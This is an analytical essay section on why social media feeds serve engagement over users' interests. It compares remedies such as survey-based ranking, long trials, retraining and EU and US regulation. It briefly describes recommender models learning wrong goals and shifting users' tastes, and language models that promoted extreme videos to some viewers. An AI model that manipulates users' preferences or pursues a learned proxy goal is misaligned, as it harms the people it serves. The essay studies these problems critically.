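In July 2026, X changed how its formula counted replies, which is the fix for a wrong metric. Changing the weights cannot correct a network that distorts its forecasts, because the new weights multiply the same distorted numbers. The fix also depends on the company wanting the result, and a company that likes the traffic from quarrels will not change the weights.

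| Remedy | If the metric is wrong | If the model learned a wrong goal | If the firm profits from the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better metric | The firm adopts it and gains | Little help, since the old metric already favoured the calmer feed | The firm ignores it or uses it to make the feed more compelling |
| Retraining and tests in changed conditions | The model pursues the bad metric more accurately | Finds and corrects the behaviour | The model earns the firm more |
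| A fine or damages | A motive to change but no method | A motive to change but no method | Makes the harm unprofitable, if the sum is large enough |
| Published weights | Outsiders can criticise the metric | Reveals almost nothing | Shows what the firm rewards, but not why |

### Ranking by what users say

A company that ranks by the wrong metric needs a better one. *Better Feeds*, an expert group's report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, would keep some engagement signals. It treats a long comment, a purchase or a survey answer as clearer evidence of what someone wants than a click, a like or passive scrolling. The angry replies on X suggest that long comments are not always such clear evidence.

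Since surveys reach few users, a company has to train a model to predict what everyone else would have answered. It can then multiply that prediction by a weight w and add the result to a post's score. In the earlier example with a reply weight of 5, post A scored 0.015 and post B, which drew more replies, scored 0.025. Suppose 60% of users would call A worth their time and 30% would say so of B. A moves ahead when 0.015 + 0.6w is greater than 0.025 + 0.3w, which happens when w is above about 0.033. A company that sets w at 0.02 can truthfully say that it ranks by survey answers, even though B still comes first.

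In 2020, Facebook trained a model on survey answers in this way to identify posts that were "bad for the world." The technique worked, but Facebook weakened it to avoid losing visits.

Surveying people about single posts also reveals little about the mix they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) ranked posts by the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues used in their audit of X. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on each value, and each user had a weight between −1 and 1 for each value. A post's total was the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value. A post that expressed caring strongly enough to score 6 would gain 6 points for someone who gave caring a weight of 1, and lose 6 for someone who gave it −1.

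In the first experiment, 141 American X users supplied posts from their own "For You" feeds, about 270 per round. Each person saw two unlabelled lists of 20 posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they had rated as important to them, and had to say which was which. They were right in 76.1% of rounds, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised the list ranked by caring about 90% of the time, but the list ranked by "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting other people) only 47% of the time.

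In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who moved several did so 61.5% of the time. So people could tell that the sliders had changed their feed, even when they had asked for a mixture of values.

Neither experiment tested whether people preferred the new feed, felt better after using it or would have come back to it. Someone can correctly identify a feed full of caring posts and find it dull. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the feeds of 47 people who could move all 19 sliders with X's, and found a rank correlation of 0.06. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. This shows that the rankings have little in common. It doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that current algorithms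 don't reflect the values users want to see, because sorting posts by length would probably give a correlation near zero too.

The content of the feeds is more informative. X's ranking gave most prominence to posts about pleasure and novelty, while users' own settings raised posts about concern for others much more than those about status or wealth. This suggests that a firm could now build a ranking closer to its users' stated values, but it would need a long trial to find out whether users stay.

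### Measuring a year instead of a fortnight

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's group wants platforms to run such trials continuously. Each platform would exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and let an independent auditor check them. Facebook's notifications experiment shows what a company could gain from such trials.

A permanent trial of this kind misses harms that are more than a year old. The exempted users keep last year's feed, so the comparison measures only what has changed since then. If the feed was already harmful last year, both groups suffer that harm and the comparison doesn't show it. Detecting it requires a third group that gets a deliberately calmer feed.

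What a trial measures matters as much as how long it runs. In version two of the earlier example, where the angry feed earns more, a year-long trial that measured only visits and revenue would give the company no reason to change the feed. The trial would help users only if it also recorded their rating of 4 out of 10 and the company had to publish it. The group asks platforms to disclose how they measure long-term value to users and how they judge the teams that design the ranking. The second disclosure would be unusually useful for diagnosis, because an outsider could see whether a company that says it wants satisfied users promotes managers for increasing the minutes users spend each week.

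### Why feeds are not already aligned

Vendrov and Nixon asked in 2019 why companies hadn't fixed their recommenders already. They reasoned that if a better feed were easy to build and made more money, somebody would have built it. So at least one of three things must be true:

- Aligned recommenders are not worth much money.
- They are extremely difficult and expensive to build.
- The solution is a public good, so companies underinvest in it.

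If present feeds do harm, low commercial value points to a misaligned principal, because the firm would have no financial reason to stop the harm. Difficulty mostly points to a wrong metric, since a firm may want something better without knowing how to measure it. It could also point to a wrong learned goal, if the hard part is getting a model to adopt the right objective. The public-good explanation also fits a wrong metric. If a company would use a better metric but won't pay for research that its rivals can copy, publicly funded research would help more than a fine.

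Vendrov and Nixon favoured the second and third explanations. They compared the field to image recognition before AlexNet, the neural network that convinced companies to invest in the technology. They expected heavy investment once someone showed that aligned recommenders were practical and profitable. Their median estimate was that 10 to 30 researchers, working for three to five years, could bring that moment forward by three years. They also gave about a 30% chance that their model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis.

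Later evidence is mixed. Facebook's notifications experiment weakens their starting assumption, because the company would have missed a gain in usage without a year-long trial. Companies do not pursue profits that nobody has measured, so the result supports the wrong-metric diagnosis. But Facebook's decision to weaken its survey-trained model supports the explanation they set aside, that aligned recommenders are not worth much money.

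### A better metric in the wrong hands

If Vendrov and Nixon underestimated the conflict of interest, their warning about dual use matters more. A system that can reduce anger can also increase it, and one that understands people's long-term goals can become more deeply embedded in their lives.

The model of tempting content by Kleinberg and colleagues shows how this could happen. A company that earns a fixed amount per post but can't tell how much its users benefit might choose the feed that holds them for 9 posts, because a more tempting one could make them quit. If researchers give it an accurate survey measure of that benefit, it can safely switch to the more tempting feed that holds them for 14 posts, which lowers their benefit from 6 to 1.

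In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had three language models reorder YouTube's suggestions for 9,848 stretches of viewing by 97 Americans. When told only to match a person's viewing history, the models produced rankings that were more relevant than YouTube's but politically narrower. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such videos before.

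The researchers then added instructions to broaden the range of views and demote such material. Exposure to it fell substantially with all three models. The lists were less relevant than with pure personalisation, but still more relevant than YouTube's own. Nobody watched the reordered videos, so the experiment didn't measure effects on opinions or behaviour. The models weren't told to promote extremism, but a company that left out those few sentences of instructions would have got more of it.

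Partial success brings a different danger. Vendrov and Nixon point out that a feed that suppresses anger would also suppress justified anger, such as anger at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. Sorting justified anger from the rest is hard even for people. The two annotators whom Ghasemian and colleagues asked to label problematic videos agreed only moderately, scoring 0.44 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers measured exposure with an automated classifier, and 62% of the videos it flagged were actually problematic. If a platform demoted every video that such a classifier flagged, nearly four in ten of the demotions would be mistakes.

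### Correcting what the model learned

In version three of the example, the metric already favoured the calm feed, so the company has to change the model. Moving the coin in a few training levels largely fixed the CoinRun agent, and a feed could do something similar by giving 2% of its slots to randomly chosen posts. Someone who sees 200 posts a day would see four random ones. With 100 million such users, the company would collect 400 million observations a day, many of them about calm posts that its model had ranked low.

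The company can use this remedy without knowing whether its model has a wrong goal or an outdated forecast, because the new data helps with both. Before launching a new model, the company could also test it on a country or topic left out of the training data, choosing one where angry posts are known to do badly. If the company changes the metric, it should retrain any network that chooses posts directly. Changing a formula's weights is enough only when that formula, rather than the network, chooses the posts, as on X.

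The same work does damage when the metric is wrong. In version one, the angry feed raised minutes but lost the company $6 per user each year. Suppose a poor model serves the angry feed to only half of the 100 million users, losing $300 million a year. Retraining makes the model better at finding what keeps the other half scrolling, so it shows them the angry feed too, and the loss rises to $600 million.

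Limits on long-horizon training conflict more sharply with the fix for a wrong metric, which is often to reward what happens months later. A cautious engineer would keep the horizon short, because a model rewarded only for immediate reactions has less incentive to change its users' tastes. One compromise is to train the model on immediate outcomes and use the year-long trials only to choose among finished versions. That reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it, since repeated selection can also favour versions that change their users. Nobody has shown that context swapping or a penalty on preference shifts would solve this on a real feed.

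Publishing the weights can't replace these tests, because an outsider could know every weight in X's formula and still not know whether the network overrates angry posts. A regulator who suspects this should ask for the forecasts and the outcomes side by side, broken down by topic. Publishing the weights also has a drawback, because creators read them. Within weeks of X's August 2026 release, a site for creators was explaining which actions counted most.

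### What European regulators have asked for

A firm that profits from the harm will not do any of this engineering unless its financial incentives change. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose, whatever the company intended.

The European Commission, which enforces the act against those platforms, has published three sets of preliminary findings about addictive design and feeds, and none had led to a final decision by early November 2026. In the first, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, the Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It wants TikTok to switch off infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender.

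In July, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) made similar criticisms of Meta and asked for a recommender that is "less engagement-oriented". An article introducing Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of this decision "contestable" and sees its importance as mainly strategic and symbolic. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that Meta disputes the allegations and that the case was still open when the company settled a separate one. In that settlement, Meta promised to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. It will be much harder to check whether a feed has become less engagement-oriented, and by how much, than to count clicks.

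The findings of 6 November deal most directly with how the feed ranks videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes" in which people who watch videos about sadness or body image see more and more of them. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's view that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's express wish to see less of something. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on explicit preferences and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

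The threat of a fine makes sense if the principal is misaligned, since a firm losing money through its own mistake would need information more than punishment. The changes the Commission wants in the recommenders make sense if the metric is wrong. Only the regular testing it requests would do much about a wrong learned goal, and nothing in the Commission's account requires such a goal, because a model that accurately predicts what a sad person will watch would produce the same rabbit hole.

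Dropping viewing time may also do less than the Commission hopes. If TikTok removes it from the data its model learns from but still ranks videos by how long people are likely to watch, its predictions will get worse but its goal won't change. If TikTok also stops ranking by expected viewing time, the feed may rely more on likes, comments and shares, as Facebook's did after 2018. YouTube adopted watch time to escape clickbait. Much depends on whether TikTok shifts the weight from viewing time to users' explicit preferences.

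The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which TechCentral.ie puts at more than €12 billion ($13 billion) for Meta. Suppose a company facing a $13 billion fine earns an extra $800 million a year from an angry feed, as in version two, and keeps the feed for four years before a decision, gaining $3.2 billion. It would expect to lose money on the feed only if it put the chance of the full fine above about 25%. Damages like those in the American cases add to the expected cost and so lower that threshold.

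Even a large enough fine only gives the firm a reason to change, not a method for doing so. A company that doesn't know how to measure what is in its users' interest will cut whatever the regulator can see. It may remove infinite scroll but leave the ranking unchanged, or demote all political posts because it can't tell the useful ones from the rest.

### State laws and the choice of feed

American states have mostly targeted personalisation itself. The Knight-Georgetown Institute counted more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 states in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and opponents challenged many of those in court.

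New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define such a feed mainly by its use of data about the user or the user's device. New York's law was to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issued final rules. She published draft rules in September 2025, the same month a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law.

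These laws are based on the assumption that the principal is misaligned. Because the company isn't trusted to personalise a child's feed by any metric, the laws give that decision to a parent instead of requiring a better metric. The drawback is that the definition of an addictive feed covers good personalisation as well as bad. A feed that used a teenager's past behaviour to predict which posts they would later call worth their time would generally count as addictive, just like one that used the same data to maximise time spent.

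The Knight-Georgetown Institute's group would permit the first feed and even make it the default. It proposes that minors get a ranking designed for their long-term value, and that a platform which doesn't know enough to build one should use a feed without personalisation. It considers the choice between today's feeds and chronological ones a false one, partly because a chronological feed rewards whoever posts most often. The proposal requires more trust, though, because somebody has to check that the company isn't measuring time spent and calling it long-term value.

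The group would require platforms to offer adults in the United States several rankings, at least one of them built for long-term value. Elsewhere, it would make that ranking the default. The difference could be large because, as Vendrov and Nixon observed, existing controls take so much effort that almost nobody uses them. A firm that profits from a feed of angry posts also has no reason to advertise the alternative. Offering a choice works best when a firm misjudges what its users want. When the firm knows and doesn't care, most of the improvement comes from changing the default.

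### Acting before the diagnosis is settled

Companies hold most of the evidence that would settle the diagnosis. If regulators wait for that evidence, a company can delay regulation by withholding it, and a firm that profits from the harm has the most reason to do so. Waiting also exposes users to the harm for longer. The Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024 and published preliminary findings 26 months later.

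Regulators can begin with measures that help under more than one diagnosis. A well-meaning firm learns about its mistakes from audited year-long trials, which also let outsiders see what a less well-meaning firm has been ignoring. Comparing a model's forecasts with outcomes can reveal its faults, whoever owns it. Regulators can use the evidence from these measures to choose the next remedy, and can withdraw the measures if they prove useless.

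The objection to moving faster is that a badly aimed rule takes away things people want. Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, and Facebook users who lost reshared posts knew less about the news. Time limits show how much the details matter. The table applies two rules to feeds from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, using the same values as before. One rule ends every session after five posts. The other pauses the feed after every five posts, long enough for the user's reflective self to decide whether to continue.

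| Feed | Benefit with no rule | Benefit with a stop after five posts | Benefit with a pause every five posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds real interest for longer | 18 | 8.0 | 18 |
| More moreish | 6 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| More moreish still | 1 | 5.4 | 8.0 |

The compulsory stop helps users of the most tempting feed, does nothing for users of the milder one, and takes away more than half the benefit for people who were enjoying themselves. The pause helps both groups who can't stop and, if we ignore the annoyance, doesn't harm the others. A regulator unsure which feed a company was running could therefore require the pause with much less risk of harm than the stop.

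But the pause has to reach the reflective self. The European Commission found that people can easily dismiss the time-management tools on Instagram and Facebook, including those that Meta turns on by default for teenagers. In the model, if the impulsive self can dismiss the pause, every figure is the same as with no rule.
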